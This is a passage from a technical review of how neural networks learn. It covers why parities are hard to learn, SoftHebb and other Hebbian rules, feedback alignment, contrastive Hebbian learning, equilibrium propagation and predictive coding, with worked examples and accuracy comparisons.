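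Ordinary networks can learn parities of small subsets of bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits chosen from 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as the total number of bits raised to a power proportional to the size of the subset. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early, but no run did. The paper's analysis shows that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning, and this advantage accumulates before it affects accuracy. Barak and colleagues also give an example in which training the layers together works but training them one after another cannot.

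The results on random subsets leave open whether one particular parity, such as that of all the bits, is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir proved that it is for a standard network with one hidden layer, normally distributed starting weights and a little noise in each training step. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity, because a random neuron's activity is almost uncorrelated with a large parity. For 100 bits, the average squared correlation is below one in ten billion.

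Different starting weights can reverse this result. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) set every hidden weight to 1 or −1 at random and trained only the readout. With four bits, a hidden neuron's sum is 4 if every bit matches its weight, and each mismatch lowers the sum by 2. Each mismatch also reverses the product of the bits, so sums of 4, 0 and −4 go with one label and sums of 2 and −2 with the other. For d bits, a number of hidden neurons proportional to d² is enough for the readout to learn the parity of all the bits in one step, provided the neurons' activity has an upper limit. With normally distributed weights, the sum no longer determines the number of mismatches, and Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails. An untrained hidden layer can therefore succeed where backpropagation from ordinary starting weights does not. This is consistent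 with Hsu's bound because the layer suits one known parity, not the parity of every possible subset.

Gradient descent can fail to learn a target efficiently even when there are no bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication at the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parities, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently. Yet Furman and colleagues proved that every local minimum is a global one, as long as the weights are no larger than they need to be. The difficulty can come from extremely flat saddle points, where the error falls in some direction, but very slowly. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, the fall is proportional to at least the n/2-th power of the distance moved. For 30 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is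 on the order of 10⁻¹⁵. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, which can have bad local minima.

Targets for the intermediate steps remove the difficulty. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) split a parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight bits, the network first multiplies four pairs, then two pairs of the results, and then the last two. Their network was a simplified transformer (the design behind most language models) that writes out each result before computing the next. When training supplied the correct answer for every step, the network could learn any such parity in a single gradient update. They also proved that gradient methods with slightly inexact gradients fail on large parities when training supplies only the final answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion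 about learning from limited data. Its guarantee for the parity of all the bits is much better when the network writes out the intermediate results.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen the same effect with images. Each input was a set of pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of their upward or downward slopes. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a target learned well within 2,500 steps. Networks trained on the parity alone made no progress in 20,000 steps when the sets contained enough pictures.

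## What stacked Hebbian layers learn from images, with and without a teaching signal

Random bits are the worst case for a hidden layer that learns without labels, because their statistics don't indicate which bits matter. Photographs have plenty of structure, and some of it correlates with the labels. For example, fur is more common in pictures of cats, and straight edges are more common in pictures of trucks. A stack of purely Hebbian layers might therefore come close to the optimum without reaching it.

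Simply stacking Hebbian layers lowers accuracy. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained one fully connected Hebbian layer on CIFAR-10, and a readout on it scored 43.9%, compared with 55.7% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Adding a second Hebbian layer lowered the score to 32.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 36.9% to 31.5% on STL-10. The two-layer result on CIFAR-10 is worse than the 41% that Illing and colleagues got from a readout on raw pixels. A layer cannot restore what the layer below it has discarded, and here each layer learned what to keep without any information about the classes.

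### SoftHebb

Journé and colleagues got much better results when they moved the same rule, called SoftHebb, to a convolutional network. There, each hidden neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. A first-layer filter on CIFAR-10 covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, so it has 75 weights instead of the 3,072 of a fully connected neuron. It also learns from far more examples, since every image supplies about a thousand overlapping patches. Brains can't copy weights from one neuron to another, but Journé and colleagues argue that other plausible rules could make the weights of separate neurons match.

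The filters at each position compete. Krotov and Hopfield's rule ranked the neurons and changed only two of them, whereas SoftHebb gives every filter a share of the activity with a function called softmax:

share = e^(sum/τ) ÷ (total of e^(sum/τ) over all filters)

Here "sum" is the filter's weighted sum, and τ (tau) is the temperature, which sets how soft the competition is. With sums of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, three filters get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a temperature of 0.25, the first filter gets 98% of the activity, which is close to hard competition, where the winner takes everything. The weights then change by

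change in weight = η × share × (input − sum × weight)

This is Oja's rule with the share replacing the first output factor, so the weight vector of a filter with a positive sum still moves toward length 1.

If every filter followed this formula, they would all move toward the same patch, though by different amounts. SoftHebb therefore reverses the sign of the change for every filter except the winner. In the example, the first filter moves toward the patch and the other two move away. The reversal also pushes a losing filter with a positive sum away from length 1 instead of toward it. Journé and colleagues found the highest accuracy near a temperature of 1, where some filters had settled at length 1 and others had not. Those at length 1 were mostly simple stripe detectors, and the others had less standard shapes.

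The next layer receives activity computed from each filter's sum, not its share. The network subtracts the average sum of all the filters at the same position, sets negative values to zero and raises the rest to a power. Pooling then combines neighbouring positions, for example by keeping the largest value, which halves the height and width of the grid. Each layer has four times as many filters as the one before, so the total number of activities stays the same. For CIFAR-10, the three layers have 96, 384 and 1,536 filters, and the readout receives about 24,600 numbers for each image.

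The hidden layers need only one pass through the training images, partly because each filter's learning rate falls to zero as its length approaches 1. The readout then trains on labels for 50 passes, using gradient descent. Although the hidden layers train without labels, labels helped to choose their settings, because Journé and colleagues picked each layer's temperature, learning rate, filter size and activation function by the accuracy of a readout on held-out training images. The best temperatures for CIFAR-10 were 1, about 1.5 and 4, so the competition became softer from layer to layer.

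An earlier theoretical paper on SoftHebb argued that, under certain assumptions, the rule lowers the classification error without access to the labels. This can be true only if the assumptions link the labels to the clusters in the images.

### Random weights and other controls

With these changes, stacking layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.1% with one hidden layer to 80.3% with three. A network of the same design trained by backpropagation reached 84.0%. On MNIST, the Hebbian and backpropagation networks scored 99.4% and 99.5%, but this is weak evidence about the training methods because untrained layers also do well on MNIST.

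The more informative comparisons are with the same convolutional design under random weights and under hard competition:

| Hidden layers | CIFAR-10, one layer | STL-10, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Hard competition | 62.7% | 54.8% |
| SoftHebb | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| Backpropagation | 72.4% | 74.5% |

Hard competition did worse than no learning at all, by 13 points on STL-10. Its filters were simple stripe detectors in the first layer and stayed simple in the deeper ones. SoftHebb beat random weights on both collections, so its advantage does not come only from the architecture. Its deeper neurons also responded to more complex things. On STL-10, first-layer neurons responded most strongly to tiny patches that could come from any kind of object, while fourth-layer neurons responded most strongly to large patches showing particular kinds of object.

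SoftHebb beat backpropagation on STL-10, but its Hebbian layers learned from the collection's many unlabelled images, while the backpropagation network had only the labelled ones. The result shows the value of unlabelled images when labels are scarce, and backpropagation can use those too. Journé and colleagues list 86.3% for SimCLR, against 76.2% for SoftHebb. SimCLR uses backpropagation to make a network respond similarly to two altered copies of the same image. Its network, ResNet-18, was deeper than SoftHebb's, so the ten-point difference is not all due to the learning rule. When they continued training the SoftHebb network by backpropagation on the labelled images, its score rose to 78.5%. The Hebbian features were evidently a good starting point for the task, but not the best the network could learn.

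SoftHebb's limits are clear on ImageNet, where a network with five hidden layers scored 27.3%. The same network with random weights scored 14.0%, so about half of the accuracy was there before the hidden layers learned anything. Journé and colleagues ran this test only once, trained the Hebbian layers on a tenth of the images, and lacked the computing power to compare the result with backpropagation. They did compare the two methods on ImageNette, a subset with ten easily distinguished classes, where SoftHebb scored 81.0% and backpropagation scored 85.3%.

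Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning With Global Direction*, later reported the missing figure for the full collection. In the SoftHebb architecture, SoftHebb scored 26.1% and backpropagation 58.8%. The gap thus grew from four points with ten classes to 33 points with a thousand. This would be expected if the Hebbian layers capture broad differences between images but miss fine ones, such as those between dog breeds, which matter only because someone has given the breeds different labels.

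They also found a larger gap between SoftHebb and backpropagation on CIFAR-10, about seven points instead of four. They got 80.4% with SoftHebb, almost exactly the original result, but 87.0% with backpropagation, three points more than Journé and colleagues had.

### What depth, width and architecture contribute

Going from one SoftHebb layer to three added nine points on CIFAR-10, but each added layer was also four times as wide as the last, so the gain did not come from depth alone. Journé and colleagues tested networks whose width stayed constant, doubled or quadrupled from layer to layer, and concluded that accuracy rises with depth only if the network also widens enough. Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that SoftHebb improved with depth in only some of these settings. They report that design changes could make a deep SoftHebb network less accurate than a single layer.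 SoftHebb layers probably need width for the same reason as fixed random layers, which is that neither kind has features tailored to the task.

The function between layers matters almost as much. Journé and colleagues call it less crucial than the competition and the widening, yet their own figures for the three-layer network show a large effect:

| Function between layers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Subtract the average, drop negatives, raise to a power | 80.3% |
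| Drop negatives, raise to a power | 79.1% |
| Drop negatives only | 70.7% |
| Softmax | 54.1% |

Dropping negative values is the standard choice in networks trained by backpropagation. With this choice, the three Hebbian layers did no better than one layer with the tuned function. Some of the drop in performance may be due to other settings, which the researchers did not readjust for each function.

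Soft competition alone is certainly not enough. FastHebb, another family of Hebbian methods, includes a version with soft competition and a version that extracts principal components. Hua and colleagues tested both in the network their developers had used, which has four convolutional layers of 96, 128, 192 and 256 filters and a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons. The competitive version scored 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and the principal-component version 67.7%. On ImageNet they scored 4.8% and 19.4%, so the competitive version did worse there than random weights did in SoftHebb's wider network. Backpropagation performed similarly in the two networks, with 87.0% and 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 58.8% and 56.6% on ImageNet. An error signal can adapt the features to the architecture, but with a Hebbian rule someone has to choose an architecture in which the learned features happen to be useful.

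Published scores for Hebbian networks can also depend a good deal on backpropagation. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) reran FastHebb on CIFAR-10 and got about 35% from the Hebbian stage and about 85% after a further stage of gradient training.

The same study tested depth in fully connected networks. The task was to classify short video clips from three collections, and the inputs were summaries of the sound and picture that large pretrained networks had already computed. The Hebbian weights could not be negative, and only about a tenth of the connections remained after training. These were the accuracies with one hidden layer and with five:

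| Rule and depth | AVE | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, one layer | 58.7% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Hebbian, five layers | 58.9% | 60.1% | 56.9% |
| Backpropagation, one layer | 65.7% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Backpropagation, five layers | 54.2% | 62.0% | 59.1% |

The four extra Hebbian layers brought no meaningful gain. With ten hidden layers, training became unstable, and accuracy on the hundred classes of VGGSound100 dropped to between 7% and 10%. Inoue and colleagues suggest two reasons for the plateau. Weights that cannot be negative restrict what a layer can compute, and each layer behaves like a principal component analysis that passes on mainly the variance left over from the previous layer. They think the first reason matters more, because a similar rule without the restriction had worked better in deep networks on MNIST.

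However, this is weak evidence about depth in general. Backpropagation with equally sparse connections also lost accuracy on two of the three collections, probably because the pretrained networks had already done the processing that depth helps with. Inoue and colleagues were also aiming for representations that keep little beyond what the task needs, rather than for accuracy, and by their measure the Hebbian networks did keep less than those trained by backpropagation. But on VGGSound100, ordinary principal component analysis with the same kind of readout scored 67.8%, higher than any of their Hebbian networks, though it retained far more information about the input.

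Without labels, a newer rule does somewhat better than SoftHebb. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.9% for SoftHebb in the same network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new rule reaches 40.3% and SoftHebb 34.1%. SoftHebb's CIFAR-10 score is slightly lower here than in its own network. The new rule passes gradients through a small auxiliary projection attached to each layer, so it is unsupervised but not purely Hebbian.

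### A label shared by every layer

If the layers lack information about the classes, the simplest remedy is to give every layer the label. Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, does this by assigning each hidden neuron to a class before training. In a digit network, a tenth of the neurons in every layer belong to the digit 0, a tenth to the digit 1, and so on. The connections don't depend on these assignments, so a "3" neuron receives input from neurons of all classes in the layer below.

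For each training image, the method works as follows.

1. The image passes through the whole network. Within each class group, only the neurons with the largest activities, positive or negative, stay active.
2. Each class gets a score, which is the average squared activity of its active neurons, added up over all the layers. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.
3. If the answer is right by a wide enough margin, nothing changes. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores divided by their sum.
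4. Otherwise, the neurons of the correct class learn with a plus sign and those of the highest-scoring wrong class with a minus sign, in every layer. The rest do not learn.

Suppose the correct class scores 6 and its closest rival 5. The margin is 1/11, or about 0.09. The MNIST network requires a margin of 0.10, so it learns from this image. The CIFAR-10 network requires only 0.05, so it skips the image. If a connection has an input activity of 2 and an output activity of 3, its Hebbian product is 6, which counts as +6 if the receiving neuron belongs to the correct class and −6 if it belongs to the rival.

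The rule mixes the product with a running average of earlier products and keeps only the sign of the result, so every active connection into a neuron takes a step of the same size. A second term, output² × weight, limits weight growth exactly as in Oja's rule. The network sends no signals backward and needs no separately trained readout.

The method in effect avoids credit assignment by treating every hidden neuron as an output neuron. Since input × output is the gradient of half the squared output, the signed products point toward a higher score for the correct class and a lower one for its rival within each layer separately. They don't depend on what the layers above do with that layer's activity. A first-layer neuron assigned to "cat" learns to respond strongly to cats, even if detecting a texture shared by cats and dogs would be more useful to the network.

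Over four runs, the networks averaged 98.1% on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. Loverich also measured how well each layer's scores classify the images without the others:

| Layers in the score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.9% | 11.2% |
| Second | 91.6% | 32.6% |
| Third | 98.1% | 72.0% |
| All three | 98.1% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first layer is barely better than guessing at the task it was trained on, which is understandable because its filters see only 3 by 3 pixels. Its activities must still be useful to the layers above, since the third layer reaches 72%. Summing the layers' scores beats the third layer alone by nearly nine points, so the weak scores of the lower layers contain some evidence that the third layer's score lacks. A linear readout would measure the representations differently, because a layer can hold usable features even when its most active neurons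 are not in the right class.

It is hard to say how much, if at all, sharing the label improved the hidden layers, because Loverich did not test the same network trained with backpropagation, with random weights or without the label. Loverich offers other published results only as reference points. The MNIST score is slightly below the 98.4% that Illing and colleagues got with a random hidden layer. The CIFAR-10 score is about the same as SoftHebb's, but the network has 55.7 million weights, compared with about 6 million for SoftHebb and its readout. Loverich also used the test images while developing the method. The result does show that a Hebbian network can classify photographs fairly well without a gradient-trained readout.

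One reason to expect little improvement is that the teaching signal carries little information. There are ten possible correct classes, nine possible rivals for each, and the option of skipping the image, which makes 91 possible messages. Each image therefore provides at most 6.5 bits for adjusting all 55.7 million weights.

Krutsylo's *The Hebbian Forward-Forward Algorithm* supplies label information in another way, by giving each layer images paired with right or wrong labels. A score computed from the layer's own activity then controls the Hebbian change. This method also works without gradients, but it was less accurate than backpropagation even on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

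### One bit for every weight

Hua and colleagues went much further and gave each weight its own instruction. Their method computes the SoftHebb change without the reversal for losing filters, throws away its sign, and takes the sign from the gradient instead:

change in weight = η × direction × |share × (input − sum × weight)|

The direction is +1 if raising the weight would lower the network's error and −1 if it would increase the error. The paper's formula adds the sign of the gradient without the minus sign that descent needs. This is presumably a notation error, since the reported accuracies would be impossible with the formula as written.

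The effect on ImageNet was dramatic:

| Network | Best purely Hebbian rule | Hebbian size, gradient sign | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb's | 26.1% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| FastHebb's | 19.4% | 50.8% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | not tested | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-18 | not tested | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | not tested | 73.1% | 76.0% |

In SoftHebb's own architecture, the sign closes 84% of the gap between the Hebbian rule and backpropagation. The method also no longer needs that special architecture. It comes within three to six points of backpropagation on VGG-16 and the ResNets, which are standard designs developed for backpropagation. In the CIFAR-10 tests with layers of equal, doubled and quadrupled width, accuracy now rose with depth in every case.

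Very deep networks could also be trained, but the extra layers added little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNets with 20, 110 and 1,202 layers scored 86.7%, 87.2% and 87.0%, although the largest had 70 times as many weights as the smallest.

The method still needs backpropagation to compute the sign, so it is not a local alternative to backpropagation. Each step runs the full backward pass, using the true forward weights in reverse, and then keeps only one bit per weight. Hua and colleagues present the sign as a stand-in for chemicals such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction of a synaptic change. But dopamine carries much the same signal to many synapses, whereas this method sends almost 6 million separate bits at each step to the CIFAR-10 version of SoftHebb's network. The method is useful for measuring what the Hebbian rule lacks, which is mostly the direction in which each weight should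 move.

A brain might need fewer bits than that. In a fully connected layer whose inputs are never negative, a single example changes all of a neuron's incoming weights in the same direction, set by the sign of the neuron's error signal, so one bit per neuron would be enough. Here the signs differ from weight to weight because the network averages over many examples before each step.

To test whether the Hebbian part still contributes anything, Hua and colleagues kept the sign of each weight's step but made all the steps the same size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.0% in SoftHebb's network, from 84.0% to 73.4% in FastHebb's, and from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer ResNet. The Hebbian step sizes did better than equal ones in all three networks, with the largest advantage in the ResNet, the deepest of them.

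It is less clear that correlation between the neurons is the reason. The true gradient is input × error signal, so any step size that grows with the input matches one of the gradient's two factors. The Hebbian step size is roughly input × share, which keeps the input factor but replaces the size of the error with the result of the competition. A control with steps proportional to the input alone would have separated the two contributions. The version with equal steps also lacked momentum (a running average of past steps) and the other aids that practical sign-based methods use, so 63.2% is not the best result that signs alone can give.

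A better architecture can easily be mistaken for a better learning rule, as in a more recent result from Abel and Ullman (2026). *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* reports 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet for a network of five convolutional layers trained with a Hebbian-type local update. Ordinary networks trained by backpropagation scored 35.6% with the same number of units and 37.1% with twice as many. However, the local update multiplies the input activity by a signal from a second, top-down network. When the two networks' weights match, as they did in this experiment, the update is mathematically identical to backpropagation. The gain must therefore come from the architecture, which gives each unit separate channels for positive and negative values. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected version of this design scored 56.5% with the local update and 56.4% with standard backpropagation.

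## Carrying a teaching signal to hidden neurons by local means

Hua and colleagues brought Hebbian learning close to backpropagation on ImageNet by giving each weight one bit of information, but they used backpropagation to compute the bits. A brain, or a chip that works like one, needs a physical way to get such information to its connections. Proposals for this learning channel range from a single number that all connections share to a separate error signal for every hidden neuron, and backpropagation delivers no more than that.

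### One reward for the whole network

A three-factor rule multiplies a product of local quantities by a third factor, such as a reward that dopamine broadcasts to many synapses at once. Rewards usually arrive after the activity that earned them, so each synapse must keep a fading record of recent events, called an eligibility trace:

trace = decay × previous trace + local product

change in weight = η × reward × trace

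If a synapse's trace of past events is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, an event from ten steps ago still counts for 35% of its original value. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) builds such a trace from the timing of spikes on the two sides of a synapse. The evidence that this supports gradient-based learning comes from theory and simulation, not from recordings of real synapses.

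If the local product is input × output, a reward strengthens whatever the neuron usually does, even if that had nothing to do with the reward. Input × noise works better, where the noise is a random deviation of the neuron's sum from its usual value, because the rule then reinforces deviations that happened to help.

Suppose two hidden neurons have error signals of 2 and 1, so that raising their sums slightly raises the error by two times and one times that amount. Each sum randomly goes up or down by 0.1. To estimate a neuron's error signal, multiply the change in the error by that neuron's deviation and divide by 0.1²:

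| Deviations | Change in error | Estimate for neuron 1 | Estimate for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | +0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.3 | 3 | 3 |

The estimates average 2 and 1, which are the correct values, though half of the estimates for the second neuron have the wrong sign.

With more neurons, each estimate is the neuron's own error signal plus every other neuron's error signal with a random sign. The other neurons' signals cancel over many trials, so the rule follows the gradient on average. But the variance of a single-trial estimate is the sum of the other neurons' squared error signals. If 5,000 neurons have error signals of equal size, the noise is typically about 71 times as large as the signal, and averaging it down to the size of the signal takes about 5,000 trials. The rule also needs the *change* in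 the error, so something has to compare each reward with the reward expected without the deviations. Any inaccuracy in that expectation adds more noise.

### One score for each layer

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, gives each layer its own score and has no backward pass. It needs negative examples, such as an image combined with a wrong label, as well as positive ones with the right label. The score of a layer, which Hinton called its goodness, is the sum of its squared activities. Training raises the goodness for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones:

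change in weight = η × (1 − p) × input × output, for a positive example

change in weight = −η × p × input × output, for a negative example

Here p is the layer's estimate of the probability that the example is positive, which rises from 0 to 1 as the goodness passes a threshold. If two neurons have activities of 1 and 2, the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 4, p is about 0.73, so a positive example changes each weight by 0.27η times the Hebbian product and a negative one by −0.73η times the product. Each layer also rescales its activities to a fixed length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could use the goodness of the layer below without learning anything new.

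These changes exactly follow the gradient of each layer's own objective, not that of the network's final error. A lower layer receives no information about which features the layers above could use, a limitation that Loverich's class groups share. Even so, Abel and Ullman cite an accuracy of 35.7% on Tiny ImageNet for a variant called self-contrastive forward-forward, in a network with five convolutional layers. Their own plain network of similar size scored about the same with backpropagation, but the results come from separate experiments, so they are weak evidence about which rule is better.

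### Target activity that travels backward

Another way to help hidden neurons is to give them something like the targets that clamping gives output neurons. *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (Knoblauch, 2026) combines this idea with a broadcast reward. Neighbouring layers in its network are connected in both directions, with separate weights for each direction.

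1. An image activates the layers one after another, up to the output.
2. If the answer is right, a Hebbian-type rule strengthens the connections between the patterns that have just occurred.
3. If the answer is wrong, a negative reward factor makes the same rule weaken those connections.
4. After a wrong answer, the correct output neuron also becomes active and starts a second wave of activity, which travels backward while the image's wave travels forward. The two waves meet in a hidden layer, and the rule links the patterns they have produced.

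The backward wave activates hidden neurons already associated with the correct class, and the Hebbian step connects the image to them. No neuron has to transmit an error signal, and the forward and backward weights don't have to match.

The best network, with four hidden layers, reached 94.4% on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. Knoblauch calls this accuracy comparable to that of more demanding models. That is generous, since even a random hidden layer does better on the original grey images. Knoblauch also chose the network's settings by their accuracy on the test images. The weakening step raised accuracy from 84% to 88% in an early experiment. Knoblauch acknowledges the basic weakness that the label starts the same backward wave for every image of a class, so it can't provide different targets for a slanted 7 and an upright one.

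### Error signals through random weights

Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing error signals that depend on the particular image. To do so, it sends errors backward through connections whose weights equal the forward weights, and how a brain could keep the two equal is known as the weight transport problem. Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, gives up on equality. It follows the same steps as backpropagation but uses fixed random feedback weights. In the linear chain with one hidden neuron, a random number b replaces the second weight, w₂:

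change in w₁ = η × input × b × (target − output)

change in w₂ = η × input × w₁ × (target − output)

This can work because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. Multiplying the change in w₁ by w₁ gives the same result as multiplying the change in w₂ by b. With small steps, b × w₂ and ½ × w₁² therefore grow by the same amount. As w₁ grows from a small starting value, w₂ tends to take on the sign of b, and the random feedback then pushes w₁ in the right direction.

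After a bad start, the error can grow before it shrinks. Suppose the input is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and the target is 0, as in the original example of the chain, and b is −1. The feedback has the wrong sign, so the first weight grows when it should shrink. The output climbs from 1 to about 1.69, then falls to the target once the second weight has shrunk enough.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), tested whether such methods work on difficult tasks. They also tested target propagation, in which the backward connections learn to invert the forward ones. These learned inverses convert the desired output into a target activity for each hidden layer, and each layer then learns to match its target. A correction for imperfect inverses keeps the targets close to the layer's current activity.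 Bartunov and colleagues connected each neuron to a small patch of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but let every neuron have its own weights. These were the test accuracies:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | 98.5% | 60.5% | 1.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 98.7% | 62.6% | 6.9% |
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 67.6% | 28.6% |
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 99.0% | 68.1% | 36.1% |

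The methods differ very little on MNIST, but the alternatives to backpropagation fail on ImageNet. The target propagation in the table used a gradient to set the targets for the last hidden layer. Without that gradient, its accuracy on ImageNet was only 0.7%. One likely reason is that a class label contains too little information to specify useful hidden activities, much as in Knoblauch's network.

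Bartunov and colleagues warned that better settings might improve these results, and that researchers had spent years refining network designs for backpropagation. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a more recent system that also learns a backward network. This network reconstructs the input from a representation of the concept, a much richer task than converting a label into targets. Wang et al. report performance comparable to backpropagation's on image recognition, image generation and sequential regression.

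### Contrastive Hebbian learning

Feedback can also deliver an error by changing the hidden neurons' activity. In contrastive Hebbian learning, connections run in both directions and training alternates between two phases. In the free phase, the network receives only the input and settles. In the clamped phase, the output neurons are also held at their targets, and the feedback connections pass this influence on to the hidden neurons. The rule is Hebbian in the clamped phase and anti-Hebbian in the free phase:

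change in weight = η × (product of activities when clamped − product of activities when free)

Learning stops when the network produces the targets by itself, because the two phases are then identical.

The linear chain shows how this relates to the gradient. Let the feedback connection have the weight γ × w₂, where γ is a small number that makes the feedback weak. The hidden activities in the two phases are

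free: w₁ × input + γ × w₂ × free output

clamped: w₁ × input + γ × w₂ × target

Subtracting the first from the second leaves γ × w₂ × (target − free output). Since the input is the same in both phases, the first weight changes by

change in w₁ = η × γ × input × w₂ × (target − free output)

Apart from the factor γ, which a higher learning rate in the first layer can offset, this approaches the gradient step as the feedback gets weaker. The second weight changes by η × (clamped hidden activity × target − free hidden activity × free output). With weak feedback, the two hidden activities are almost equal, so this is approximately the delta rule. If there are several output neurons, their contributions to each hidden neuron add up as they do in backpropagation. Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung extended the result to networks with more layers in 2003.

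With γ at 0.001 and the same starting weights and target of 0, the change in the first weight, divided by γ, is −2.01η, and the change in the second is −0.504η. The gradient gives −2η and −0.5η. If w₂ is 4 and the target is 1, the first change becomes −4.13η, and the gradient gives −4η. A purely Hebbian formula could not distinguish these two cases, but here the feedback connection brings the value of w₂ to the hidden neuron.

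However, this accuracy requires the hidden activity to differ very little between the phases. The difference is only 0.002 in the first case, and ordinary fluctuations in a brain could easily hide it. The feedback weights must also match the forward weights, so the weight transport problem remains.

### Nudging a network toward the target

Equilibrium propagation replaces clamping with a slight nudge. It applies to networks that settle into a state of low energy, as Hopfield networks do. During training, the energy gets an extra term:

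total energy = energy + β × error

When β is 0, the network settles freely. A small positive β pulls the outputs slightly toward their targets. Comparing the two resting states gives the gradient of the error.

1. At rest, the total energy has a slope of zero with respect to every activity. Small shifts in the activities therefore have almost no effect on it.
2. If β changes slightly, the total energy at rest therefore changes at a rate equal to the error. If a weight changes slightly, it changes at a rate equal to the slope of the energy with respect to that weight, with the activities held fixed.
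3. Taking two slopes one after the other gives the same result in either order. The slope of the error with respect to a weight must therefore equal the rate at which the energy's slope for that weight changes with β.
4. That rate is approximately the difference between the energy's slopes in the nudged and free states, divided by β.

In Hopfield's energy, the slope for a weight is minus the product of the two activities. Gradient descent on the error is then approximately

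change in weight = (η/β) × (product of activities when nudged − product of activities when free)

Equilibrium propagation is a form of contrastive Hebbian learning that nudges the outputs toward the target instead of clamping them to it. It needs two phases, time for the network to settle in each, and equal weights in both directions. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) got their best results by comparing the network's state after a nudge toward the target with its state after an equal nudge away from it. This cancels the largest error in the gradient approximation.

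They applied the method to predictive coding, in which every layer tries to match a prediction computed from the layer below:

energy = ½ × Σ (activity − prediction)²

Without a nudge, a forward pass makes every activity equal its prediction, so the energy is zero. A nudge at the output creates a prediction error there. The hidden activities then shift to reduce the energy, which spreads the error back toward the input. In a linear network, each weight changes in proportion to the input activity times the receiving neuron's prediction error.

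In the chain with a target of 0, a nudge with β = 0.01 moves the hidden activity from 0.5 to about 0.481 and the output from 1 to about 0.952. The prediction errors are −0.019 at the hidden neuron and −0.0095 at the output. The hidden error is twice the output error because the weight between the two neurons is 2. Divided by β, the weight changes are −1.90η and −0.46η, close to the gradient's −2η and −0.5η.

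Predictive coding networks have more often learned with their outputs clamped to the targets. In the chain, full clamping gives changes of −0.4η and −0.02η, so the first is 20 times the second instead of four times. Kerjan and colleagues found that the choice between clamping and nudging matters more as tasks get harder. A weaker form of clamping, which moves the outputs only part of the way to their targets, did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, nudging did much better.

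The main result of Kerjan and colleagues is on full-size ImageNet, where a ten-layer convolutional network left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 13.2% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. In 2018 the corresponding errors were 82.5% for feedback alignment and 49.1% for backpropagation without shared weights, a gap of 33 percentage points that has since shrunk to one.

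However, the 2026 network doesn't meet the conditions of the 2018 test, because it shares weights across positions in the image and its settling process sends errors backward through the forward weights. It demonstrates that settling and small nudges can replace an explicit backward pass on a large task, but not how a brain could match its feedback weights to its forward weights. Kerjan and colleagues simulated the settling on graphics processors, so it remains open whether a physical device could carry it out efficiently.

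Two phases may not be necessary. A predictive coding network has no errors in its free state, so a single nudged state is enough to compute the weight changes. A version that randomly nudged each example toward or away from its target remained competitive even on full-size ImageNet.

Depth has been a harder problem, because the prediction errors can fade or grow as they spread through many layers. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports training networks of more than 100 layers with little tuning, but only on simple tasks. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that in linear networks with suitable scaling, the weight changes approach the gradient when the network is much wider than it is deep. In experiments on wide nonlinear networks, including transformers, the two also agreed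 closely.

### Feedback weights that learn to match

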